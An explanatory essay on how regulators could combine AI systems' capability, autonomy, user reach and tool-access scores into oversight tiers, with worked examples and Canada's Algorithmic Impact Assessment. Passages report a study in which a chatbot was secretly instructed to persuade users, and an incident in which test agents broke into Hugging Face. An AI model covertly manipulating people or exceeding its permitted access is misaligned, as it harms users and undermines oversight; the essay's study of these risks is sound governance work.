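# Combining several risk dimensions into a single regulatory tier for AI systems

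## What a tier is, what goes into it and the ways to combine them

Risk tiering means sorting AI systems into a few classes so that the ones most able to do serious harm get the most oversight. The idea is older than AI, and *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) places it in the tradition of risk-based regulation, in which a regulator concentrates on the most dangerous activities and asks less of the rest. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, has four such classes. Companies that build the most advanced models set their own tiers in their safety policies, and organisations that run AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by acting on a computer as well as producing text) can use scoring tools to sort their systems in-house.

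A tier is a class of systems that share the same oversight duties. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) gives a small working example for agents that organisations build for themselves. Its lowest tier calls for measures such as documentation and audit logs. The middle tier adds limits on the agent's behaviour, closer monitoring and a kill switch, and the top tier calls for external validation.

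A trigger is the condition that puts a system into a tier. Some triggers involve no measurement. For example, *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* points out that under the EU Act, a system's tier depends mainly on whether its intended purpose appears on a list that legislators drew up in advance. Other triggers use measurements, usually several, and someone has to decide how to combine them.

A combination rule is a function that turns scores on several properties of an AI system into one tier. Two regulators who agree on every fact about a system can still put it in different tiers if they use different rules. Suppose a system runs the control equipment in one chemical plant. Its general ability is modest and only a handful of engineers deal with it, but it works for long stretches without asking anyone, and it can open valves. One regulator averages the scores, gets a middling number and asks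 for routine paperwork, while the other goes by the worst score and puts the system in the top tier.

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) presents a dashboard that grades nine AI developers on dangers such as help with chemical weapons or cyber-attacks. A switch above the grades lets the reader choose the combining method, either "worst case" or "average".

A dimension is a property that affects risk. Nobody can observe most of these properties directly, so each needs an indicator, which is a measurable stand-in. Four dimensions matter most here: what the system can do (capability), how far it acts without human approval of each step (autonomy), how many people or organisations use it (deployment breadth), and which outside systems it can read from, change or operate (tool access). *Recital 111* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, mentions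 user numbers, autonomy and available tools among the criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk.

Another list comes from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), whose *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* describes agents by autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. It keeps the gradings separate in an "agentic profile" for each kind of agent. Liu and colleagues list twelve dimensions, including how sensitive an agent's data are and whether anyone can undo its actions. A profile is enough for understanding a system, but a law that imposes one set of duties needs a rule for combining the gradings into one result.

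### Ordinal and ratio scales

Before scores go into a formula, it helps to know what kind of numbers they are. The standard vocabulary comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946), which classifies scales by how their numbers can be transformed without losing the information they carry.

An ordinal scale gives an order and no distances. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals: we know which of two minerals is harder, but the gap between ranks 3 and 4 need not equal the gap between ranks 4 and 5. One could relabel the ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 as 1, 2, 3, 10 and lose nothing, because the order survives. A ratio scale has a true zero and equal units, as when we count eggs. Twelve eggs are twice as many as six, and the only harmless change to the numbers is a change of unit, such as counting in dozens. (Stevens also described an interval scale, which has equal steps and an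 arbitrary zero. Celsius temperature is one: 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.)

Adding or averaging risk scores to set a tier assumes equal steps between scores, but many risk scores are only ranks. Stevens thought that averaging ordinal scores is wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal, but that people often get useful results that way and a ban would do little good. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that people who use his terms fail to deal with the classical criticisms and ignore decades of progress in data analysis. An indicator's scale type is perhaps best treated as a warning about which calculations may mislead.

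### The four dimensions and their indicators

Capability is what a model can do, especially in dangerous fields such as weapons and cyber-attacks. The indicator that is easiest to measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Compute is a ratio scale, with a true zero and equal units, so multiples are meaningful. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, fifty times the 10²⁵ at which EU law presumes systemic risk.

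*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists several advantages of compute as a measure: fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it, a developer can estimate it before building the model, and outsiders who operate or monitor computing facilities may be able to check it. But better algorithms get more ability out of the same compute, so thresholds become outdated, and models that handle different kinds of data need very different amounts. Compute also doesn't measure how a model spreads through the economy. The California report would use compute, if at all, as an easy first filter. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that reinforcement learning (a different kind of training) and test-time compute (the computing power a model uses while it runs) now matter more relative to the initial training than they did. Epoch AI estimates that the compute behind frontier language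 models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020. The first model it placed above 10²⁶ operations came out in February 2025, and its trend line projects around thirty by the start of 2027.

Compute is measured on a ratio scale, but that scale does not carry over to capability, the dimension it indicates. A model with twice the compute is not in any clear sense twice as capable. Capability is also not the same as risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats capability as an imperfect proxy for risk, and compute as a more indirect one.

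Benchmark indices come closer to capability itself. A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks, and an index merges many benchmarks into one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model m gets an estimated capability C, every benchmark b gets an estimated difficulty D and a steepness α, and the model's expected score is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)),

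where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Fitting all these values at once to a large collection of results puts models on a single scale even where they took different tests. Epoch AI set that scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet stands at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The steps are supposed to be equal but the zero is arbitrary, which makes this an interval scale. One may compare the gaps between models, and one may not say that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. (Even the equal steps are in dispute: the online essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that they come from the choice of curve.)

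*Frontier AI Auditing* notes that a system that learned from particular kinds of data might be dangerous in one field and still do badly on broad benchmarks, so a general index can miss it. Developers therefore also test for dangerous capabilities, and their safety policies state the results that would matter as thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier policy of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. One threshold in that policy was the ability to give significant help with weapons of mass destruction to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Another was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The review found a precise quantitative definition for only one of the policy's capability thresholds. These results are ordinal, since a model is either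 past a threshold or short of it and the distance has no unit.

Autonomy has a better-known grading, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and it distinguishes five levels by the user's remaining role. It illustrates all five with the same agent, given the same tools and asked each time to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

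| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and leads the work; the agent suggests searches and summarises on demand |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent divide the tasks; the user can edit or take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and leads, and asks for preferences and feedback; the user can pause it and request changes |
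| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants sign-off on a consequential action |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch |

These levels are ordinal, so the steps between them may differ in size. The step from approver to observer looks larger than the step from collaborator to consultant because it takes away the user's last say over individual actions. The same number can also mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for agents, includes an older scale by Morris and colleagues that names the AI's role instead of the user's. On that scale the AI is a consultant at level 2 and a collaborator at level 3, while on the newer one the user is a collaborator at level 2 and a consultant at level 3. If a form has an "autonomy level"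 field but does not name the scale, the numbers entered will not be comparable.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A highly capable agent that must consult its user before every action has less autonomy than a mediocre one that handles simple jobs alone. To measure autonomy, they propose an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it misses a target success rate, a standby user becomes gradually more involved, starting with approvals and then advice, until the agent reaches the target. The least involvement that suffices determines the agent's level. This method doesn't fully separate autonomy from capability, because an agent that fails alone gets a lower level whether it wasn't good enough or its designers made it wait for permission.

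Deployment breadth, which EU law calls reach, is the number of people or organisations that use a system. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes a way to measure it and discusses harms that only become systemic through wide use, such as the effects of a model's biases. A slight bias against some group of job applicants affects hiring at one firm if only that firm uses the model, but across the job market if most employers do. User counts form a ratio scale, so ten million users are ten times as many as one million. They need a definition, because registered accounts, monthly users and business customers give very different totals. Where no user numbers are public, researchers use proxies. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, approximated the use of agent tools by counting downloads, which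 showed roughly where in the world people downloaded the tools but not whether they ran them.

Those tools are the remaining dimension. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes tools as operations that external services provide, such as reading an email, transferring funds or deleting a file. Under the predominant standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the software that hosts the agent requests a list of tools from a server and then calls the ones it needs. An agent can discover new tools while it is running, and no central authority checks that a tool's description covers everything the tool does. An inventory of tools made during an assessment may therefore be wrong a week later.

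Stein classified 177,436 public MCP tools by what they do and where they work. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model. A tool may work in a narrow setting, such as a single payment service, or in an open one, such as a web browser. Tools that act in open settings widen the range of possible actions most. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of all tool use between November 2024 and February 2026.

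The usual indicator for tool access is the scope of an agent's permissions, which is ordinal. In the framework of Liu and colleagues, the scale for "action authority" runs from read-only or advisory access, through creating and modifying content, to full authority to execute transactions. Counting tools would give a ratio scale but a poor indicator, because an agent with one tool that controls a computer's mouse can do more than an agent with fifty tools that look up train times.

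Tool access and autonomy are separate dimensions, but they are easy to confuse because people tend to picture an agent with a lot of both. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent with only a calculator may run all day without supervision, while an agent with many tools may stop to ask for feedback. Stein likewise distinguishes the tools, which determine what actions are possible, from the configuration, which determines how many of those actions the agent can take on its own.

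A formula cannot directly combine a number such as 5 × 10²⁶ operations with a category such as "approver". Schemes therefore divide each indicator into a few levels, which makes even ratio scales ordinal. Systems with one million and nine million users may then get the same score. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a manual for indices that compare countries, warns that such categories discard a large amount of information about how the original values vary.

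### Six combination rules

Let x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ be a system's scores for capability, autonomy, breadth and tool access, each on a scale from 1 to 4. Let the w's be weights and the t's thresholds.

| Rule | Formula | A system enters the tier when |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ | S reaches a set total |
| Multiplicative | P = x₁ × x₂ × x₃ × x₄ | P reaches a set product |
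| Any-one | M = max(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) | the highest score reaches a set level |
| All-required | m = min(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) | the lowest score reaches a set level |
| Counting | N = number of dimensions with xᵢ ≥ tᵢ | N reaches a set number |
| Lookup table | T = f(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄), cell by cell | the cell for its scores names that tier |

An average is the sum divided by the number of dimensions, so it ranks systems in the same order as the sum. If every dimension has the same threshold, the any-one rule is a counting rule that requires one pass, and the all-required rule is one that requires four. If the thresholds differ, both rules still work by checking each score against its own threshold.

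The lookup table is the most general of the six rules. It lists a tier for every combination of scores, so it can reproduce any of the other rules and can also contain patterns that no simple formula gives. But someone has to justify every cell, and the number of cells grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Two dimensions with four levels each make 16 cells, which fit on a page as the familiar risk matrix, while four such dimensions make 4⁴ = 256.

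Schemes often mix rules, and the mixture may not work as it appears to. Liu and colleagues score each dimension from 1 to 3 and average the scores, but a single 3 puts an agent in the top tier so that the average can't hide a high score. An agent goes in the middle tier if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5. But the average can't reach 1.5 unless at least one score is 2 or more, which already puts the agent in the middle tier or higher. The average therefore never affects the tier, which is the highest score except where a separate provision for the five autonomy levels applies.

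The rules differ mainly in how far they allow compensation, where a low score on one dimension offsets a high score on another. In a sum, the rate of exchange is constant. If capability has weight 2 and breadth has weight 1, a one-level drop in capability cancels a two-level rise in breadth, whatever the system's starting scores. People usually set weights to express importance, but the OECD handbook points out that weights in a sum or a product work as trade-offs instead. Equal weights also fix a rate of exchange.

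Multiplying the scores also lets high ones compensate for low ones, but the effect of an extra point depends on the starting score. Raising a score from 1 to 2 doubles the product, while raising it from 3 to 4 adds only a third. A very low score is therefore harder to make up for. For example, a system with scores (1,4,4,4) has a higher sum than one with (3,3,3,3), 13 against 12, but a lower product, 64 against 81.

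The maximum (the any-one rule) and the minimum (the all-required rule) allow no compensation between dimensions, because the highest or lowest score alone sets the tier. Counting allows a little, because a pass on one dimension can make up for a failure on another, though the margin of the pass makes no difference. A lookup table can allow any amount of compensation, depending on how its entries are set.

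### Five test systems

Five invented systems illustrate the differences. The lab model is a highly capable model that its developer keeps in a test environment, with few users, no tools and a person involved in every step. The mass chatbot is a weaker model that answers questions for a very large number of people. The plant agent is the chemical-plant system that the two regulators disagreed about. The office assistant is fairly capable, works alone for long stretches, has many business users and can write to their files and mailboxes. The public agent has the top score on all four dimensions. Scores are listed in the order capability, autonomy, breadth and tool access, and the sum gives each a weight of 1.

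| System | Scores | Sum | Product | Maximum | Minimum | Dimensions at 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab model | (4,1,1,1) | 7 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Mass chatbot | (2,1,4,1) | 8 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Plant agent | (2,3,1,4) | 10 | 24 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Office assistant | (3,3,3,3) | 12 | 81 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Public agent | (4,4,4,4) | 16 | 256 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The public agent ranks first or ties for first under every rule. The office assistant ranks second by sum and by product, but last by maximum. A regulator that starts the top tier at a sum of 12 would place the office assistant and the public agent in it, while one that starts it at a maximum of 4 would include every system except the office assistant.

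Because the scores are ordinal, the top level could be labelled 10 instead of 4 on every dimension without changing any ranking within a dimension. The sums would then be 13, 14, 16, 12 and 40, and the office assistant would drop from second place to last. The order by product does not change with that label, but with 20 as the top label, the plant agent's product of 120 overtakes the office assistant's 81. The orders by maximum and by minimum stay the same under any relabelling that keeps the rankings within each dimension, provided it is the same for all four dimensions. Using the same relabelling for all four means assuming that a 3 for tool access and a 3 for capability stand for comparable amounts of danger.

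## How capability, autonomy, reach and tools lead to harm together

Whether to add scores, multiply them or go by the highest one depends on how the dimensions cause harm. A short argument leads from there to the conclusion that no single simple rule suits all of them:

1. A system's tier should depend on its expected harm.
2. AI systems cause harm through pathways, and each pathway has its own conditions.
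3. Within a pathway, harm usually requires all the conditions.
4. The pathways are alternatives, so one of them is enough.
5. A rule that treats every dimension in the same way will therefore put some systems in the wrong tier.

The first four statements are roughly true, but all of them have exceptions.

### Expected harm as the standard

Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, summed over all the harms. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that costs €1 billion counts the same as a certain loss of €1 million. The case for tying tiers to expected harm is that oversight is expensive, and a regulator with limited staff will usually prevent more damage by watching the systems that are likely to do the most. (Usually, because oversight can't reduce every kind of harm.)

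Some people reject this trade-off for the worst harms. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) connects the idea of "red lines" for AI with the treaties that ban chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines outright. On that view, a system that could help someone build a biological weapon belongs in the top tier, however unlikely the event is. The disagreement is smaller in practice than it sounds, because a harm that large dominates the sum unless its probability is minute.

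Nobody can calculate the expected harm of an AI system with much confidence. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the field as still in its infancy. An insurer can check a flood model against records of past floods, but as Jackson and colleagues point out, the catastrophes that AI risk models deal with haven't happened. Expected harm is therefore useful mainly as a standard for judging combination rules. A good rule should rank systems in roughly the same order as their expected harm would if we knew it.

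### Pathways from a capability to a harm

A pathway is a route by which a system could cause harm, together with the conditions it requires. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines a similar notion, the risk scenario, as a logically ordered chain of events from a single hazard to a concrete harm. A model that can write malicious software causes harm only when someone asks for the software, gets it, and runs it against a poorly defended computer. For this reason, Jackson and colleagues call capabilities sources of risk rather than risks.

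One capability can also matter at several points along the chain. Jackson and colleagues describe models of AI-assisted cyber-attacks in which AI could increase the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one makes, the chance of success at each step, or the resulting damage. The most important of these effects differed by type of attack.

The idea of a chain fits sudden events better than gradual ones. If a popular chatbot slowly shifts what people believe, it is hard to name the event that started it. The chain also describes a single moment, while attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. And no list of pathways is complete. The experts at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* warned that many current estimates may be lower bounds, because they include only the scenarios somebody thought of.

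### AND gates and OR gates

Engineers draw pathways to harm as fault trees. The analyst puts an unwanted event at the top and works down to its causes, joining them with logical gates. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) explains the two basic kinds of gate with examples from hardware.

The event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below it happen. In one of the handbook's examples, an electrical circuit loses power only if two fuel cells and a battery all fail. With an OR gate, one event below is enough. A valve may be closed because of a hardware fault, human error, or a test, and any of these will stop the flow. A combination gate covers cases such as two of three pumps failing.

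Three of the combination rules use the same logic as these gates, with the dimensions as inputs. An any-one rule works as an OR gate, an all-required rule as an AND gate, and a counting rule as a combination gate.

The handbook also gives an exact version of a pathway, the "minimal cut set". This is a smallest set of basic events that together cause the top event. If any one of them is missing, the others are not enough to cause it.

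Conditions can sometimes substitute for each other, which seems to contradict the claim that a pathway requires all of them. Suppose an agent does damage if it makes a bad decision and nobody checks it. The check may be missing because the agent works without approvals, or because the person who approves its actions clicks "yes" without reading. Boolean algebra deals with this by splitting the pathway in two:

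A AND (B OR C) = (A AND B) OR (A AND C).

Each resulting pathway again requires all of its conditions to be met. The split also shows a weakness in the scores, because an agent with an inattentive approver gets a low autonomy score but can still cause harm through the second pathway.

The probabilities follow from the gates. For an AND gate with two inputs, the probability of both is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given that the first has happened. A pathway i with three steps therefore has the probability

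pᵢ = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2).

For the OR gate it is easier to work out the chance that nothing happens. Pathway i fails to produce harm with probability 1 − pᵢ, and there is no harm at all only if every pathway fails. If the pathways are independent, we can multiply these chances and subtract the result from 1:

P(harm) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

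### A worked example

Take an agent with many users and consider three pathways over one year. The numbers are invented.

| Pathway | Steps, each given the ones before | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level misuse (capability and access) | Someone planning a serious attack gets access (0.2); the model gives help that this person could not find elsewhere (0.1); the attack succeeds (0.05) | 0.001 |
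| Agent error or misconduct (autonomy and tools) | The agent attempts a very damaging action (0.1); nobody stops it (0.5); its permissions are wide enough for the action to work (0.4) | 0.02 |
| Slow influence on opinion (reach) | The model's answers lean one way on a public question (0.5); enough people use it for this to matter (0.4); their opinions shift (0.25) | 0.05 |

The probability of at least one of these harms is 1 − 0.999 × 0.98 × 0.95, or about 7.0%. Adding the three probabilities gives 7.1%. According to NASA's handbook, the sum never understates the true probability, and it is accurate when the individual probabilities are small.

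Now suppose the operator removes all the agent's tools. The second pathway is no longer possible, and the total falls to about 5.1%. More autonomy would no longer change the result, because an unsupervised agent that can't act on anything can't complete that pathway. The other two pathways remain as likely as before. An additive score would reflect neither fact, since it would subtract a fixed amount for the missing tools and still add points for autonomy.

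The 7% figure counts all three harms equally, although they differ in severity. Suppose the attack causes 10,000 units of damage, the agent's action 100 and the shift in opinion 10. The expected harms are 0.001 × 10,000 = 10, 0.02 × 100 = 2 and 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, for a total of 12.5. The attack is the least likely of the three but accounts for 80% of the expected harm. Adding the expected harms gives the exact total even if the pathways are not independent, as long as the damage from one doesn't change the damage from another.

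So the calculation multiplies probabilities within each pathway and adds the results across pathways. But nothing so far justifies multiplying scores from 1 to 4 in the same way.

### How much does independence matter?

Jackson and colleagues say that most current AI risk models treat their parameters as independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified. Capabilities tend to rise together. For example, a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software escape detection.

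Assuming that the steps in a pathway are independent can cause a large error. Suppose a misuse pathway has two technical steps, and an AI model has a 10% chance of being capable of each. If the two are independent, the chance that it can do both is 1%. If every model that can do the first can also do the second, the chance is 10%, ten times as high. Conditional probabilities solve this in principle, but somebody has to estimate them. A risk model with five parameters has ten pairs to consider, and one with ten parameters has forty-five.

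The same mistake has a much smaller effect across pathways. In the worked example, the total would range from 5%, if the rarer harms happened only alongside the most common one, to 7.1%, if no two of the three harms ever happened together. So an assessor with limited time should probably spend it on the links between the steps of each pathway.

### Does reach cause harm by itself?

The pathways in the example are based on assumptions about which dimensions lead to which harms, and the evidence for these assumptions is uneven. The case that a dimension can lead to harm on its own is strongest for reach.

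*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, an external study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, argues that wide reach can make a model harmful even if it isn't especially capable. Any reasonably good language model can be biased, presenting information selectively or framing a discussion in a slanted way. For example, a chatbot might argue against AI regulation whenever the subject comes up, or fall back on gender stereotypes when it writes stories. Each conversation may have very little effect, but the effects add up over millions of users.

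The study contrasts the harm from wide use with the harm that people fear from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons. Experts disagree about how likely and how severe the harm from capable models would be. According to the study, wide use alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, so its harm is probably less severe, but it is almost certainly happening already. It also arises from ordinary use, while the dangers of high capability have more to do with deliberate misuse. The study does not cover models that run in critical places such as hospitals or power grids, where even a few users might be enough for a disaster.

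Even in this account, a widely used model does this harm only if it is also slanted, so the pathway is an AND gate that joins reach to bias. Reach appears to act alone because bias is not one of the four dimensions. The account also includes no measurement of how much a slanted model changes people's minds, and its claim that the harm is already happening depends on that effect being more than zero.

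Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion using a chatbot service they built. Registered voters in three US states first used the service for four weeks to get accustomed to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's existing view on universal basic income whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them had a single conversation with a bot that openly tried to change their minds on the same subject.

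Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. To illustrate these effects, the researchers treated one of their questions as a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500. The covert chatbot would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point, and the open conversation by 21. The 95% interval for the 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so it is compatible with no effect.

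The covert chatbot often had no chance to persuade. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen any mention of basic income, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the service. By the end, 40% still hadn't seen a mention. This rarity was only part of the explanation, because users whose earlier conversations had offered more openings later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, yet were no more persuaded. Passing remarks may also be a weak form of argument.

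For tiering, the result supports the Joint Research Centre study on severity but makes the harm look smaller than the study's examples suggest. Reach still matters. If a 1-point shift held for ten million voters who used the same chatbot, that would be 100,000 votes, and Velez and colleagues accept that effects of this size could matter in a close election. They tested only one topic and only hidden instructions, while a company could train a model to be more persuasive. Reach seems to work as a multiplier, since it determines how many people receive an effect whose size depends on other things.

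How much an AI system influences people also depends on the model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven leading models in survey experiments with 19,145 participants and found that some were clearly more persuasive than others, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. The experiments tested open attempts at persuasion, which is only one capability among many. Still, the slow-influence pathway probably depends on capability as well as reach, at least when someone is trying to persuade.

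### Does autonomy multiply the harm?

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose three tiers that determine who may obtain an AI system. They assert that autonomy multiplies the consequences of any single misuse or malfunction. They cite two earlier papers for this claim but offer no data of their own, and they describe the curves in their tier diagram as illustrative.

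In some systems, autonomy may multiply the harm that tools make possible, and add little where there are no tools. An agent that works unsupervised can repeat a mistake a thousand times before anyone notices, and the damage then depends on what its tools allow each mistake to affect.

Toh and Jain's own rule does not reflect the claim that autonomy multiplies the other risks. They rate each system on capability, autonomy, the stakes of the field it works in, and its use and safety record, and the highest of the four ratings sets the tier. A system rated in the middle tier on all four therefore gets the same tier as one that reaches it on autonomy alone, although the first should worry a regulator more if autonomy multiplies the other risks.

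AI systems with autonomy and tools can evidently do serious harm without reach, even before they have any public users. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not yet released the models involved.

### Why one simple rule misplaces some systems

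Regulators could turn each pathway to harm into conditions on the four scores. For example, misuse might require a capability score of at least 3 and a breadth score of at least 2. The breadth threshold is low because one malicious user is enough. Agent harm might require at least 3 on both autonomy and tool access, and slow influence might require a breadth score of 4. A system should be in the higher tier if it meets the conditions for at least one pathway.

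Here are four more invented systems. The expert chatbot is very capable and has many customers but no tools. The warehouse agent is a weak model that runs the machinery in one building without supervision. The sealed researcher is a very capable model that works alone for days inside one laboratory, with no outside tools. The voice remote is a weak model that unlocks doors and pays bills for many users, one confirmed command at a time.

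| System | Scores | Open pathway | Sum | Product | Maximum | Minimum | Dimensions at 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert chatbot | (4,1,3,1) | Misuse | 9 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Warehouse agent | (1,4,1,4) | Agent harm | 10 | 16 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Sealed researcher | (4,4,1,1) | None | 10 | 16 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Voice remote | (1,1,3,4) | None | 9 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The maximum, the minimum and the count are the same for all four systems. The sum and the product vary, but a cut-off high enough to exclude the sealed researcher also excludes both dangerous systems.

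Weighting the dimensions doesn't help, because on each one the expert chatbot and the warehouse agent have the same two scores between them as the sealed researcher and the voice remote. The two pairs therefore have equal combined totals under any weights, so no cut-off can have both dangerous systems above it and both harmless ones below. The same reasoning rules out weighted products and counts of how many dimensions pass their own thresholds.

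A lookup table can separate them, and so can a compound rule that copies the gates: (capability AND breadth) OR (autonomy AND tools) OR very wide breadth, with the thresholds above. Of the original five test systems, the lab model has no open pathway under this rule, the mass chatbot has one (slow influence), and the plant agent has one (agent harm). The office assistant has two, misuse and agent harm, although its highest score is only 3. The public agent has all three.

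A cautious regulator should question the result for the lab model. The rule clears it only because theft is not on the list of pathways. The model's capability is already 4, so a thief who copied it and put it online would supply the one condition still missing for misuse.

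## Adding scores

The additive rule is easy to check and gives every dimension some influence on the result. But it fixes how much a lower score on one dimension offsets a higher score on another, and that trade-off has to be right for every system, regardless of its other characteristics.

Decision theorists call the condition behind this assumption preferential independence. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set it out in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. A group of risk dimensions meets the condition if systems that differ only on those dimensions stay in the same order of danger whatever scores they share on the others. With three or more dimensions, a sum can reproduce a ranking only if every group of dimensions meets the condition.

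Adding scores assumes that the ranking of two systems doesn't depend on a score they share, and AI systems can easily violate this assumption. Suppose an unsupervised agent with a single customer scores (2,4,1,t) and a closely supervised assistant with a huge public scores (2,1,4,t), where t is tool access. When t is 1, the assistant is the greater risk, because it can still influence opinion while the agent can't act on anything. When t is 4, the agent is probably more dangerous, because it can move money or run machinery without anyone checking. An unweighted sum gives both systems 7 + t. Weights can rank either system higher, but the ranking will be the same at t = 1 and t = 4.

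Even if the dimensions met the condition, adding scores from 1 to 4 might be wrong. Keeney and Raiffa's result means that some assignment of points to levels will work, but the right points might be 1, 2, 10 and 50. The result also gives no reason to prefer sums to products, because multiplying positive scores ranks systems in the same order as adding their logarithms.

### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

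Canada's federal government adds up scores to decide how much oversight its own software gets. Departments must fill in a questionnaire about any system that makes or supports decisions about people, such as who receives a benefit or a visa. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk in six areas, and Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes how they are scored.

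| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project (reasons for automation, vulnerable clients) | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact (rights, health, income, reversibility) | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The total, as a percentage of 169, determines the level. Level I goes up to 25%, Level II to 50%, Level III to 75%, and Level IV covers anything higher. The most important boundary is between Levels II and III. The software may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but at Levels III and IV, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains, a human must make the final decision.

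Suppose a system gets the maximum points for impact and decision and none for anything else. Its total is 52 + 8 = 60 points, or 35.5%, which is only Level II. Software with the most serious effects on people's rights, health and income could therefore decide cases by itself.

This is an extreme case. A real system with such effects would also score points in other areas, but it would need about 26 more to reach Level III. A model that sorts employment insurance claims got 18 points for its data under an earlier version of the questionnaire, mostly because it used personal information, drew on several sources and connected to other IT systems. Adding those 18 points to the 60 gives 78, or 46%, which is still Level II.

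The data questions carry slightly more points than the impact questions, which is easier to defend if the levels are supposed to reflect privacy and fair procedure as well as the severity of a wrong decision. Some safeguards also apply at every level, including legal consultation, monitoring of results and a way for people to challenge decisions. Still, the weights are a matter of judgement. According to Kaye's *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, the officials in charge said they set each question's points by considering its significance relative to the other questions.

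### The mitigation discount

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, are about safeguards such as consultations, audit trails and privacy protection. A department deducts 15% from its risk score if it gets at least 80% of these points, and nothing otherwise.

A system with 90 risk points scores 53%, which puts it in Level III. With the discount, its score falls to 76.5 points, or 45%, and it moves to Level II. The department needs 62 mitigation points to get the discount, because 61 is only 79.2% of the maximum. A single point can therefore remove the requirement for a human to make the final decision. In the assessment of the claims model, the department earned one point for logging cases where staff overrode the system.

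The discount can also reverse the order of two systems. A system with 99 risk points and 62 mitigation points ends up at 49.8%, in Level II, while one with 87 risk points and 61 mitigation points stays in Level III. Many of the questions ask only whether a process exists, so the extra mitigation point may not mean that the first system's safeguards work much better, which might justify the reversal. A gradual discount would avoid the jump between 61 and 62 mitigation points.

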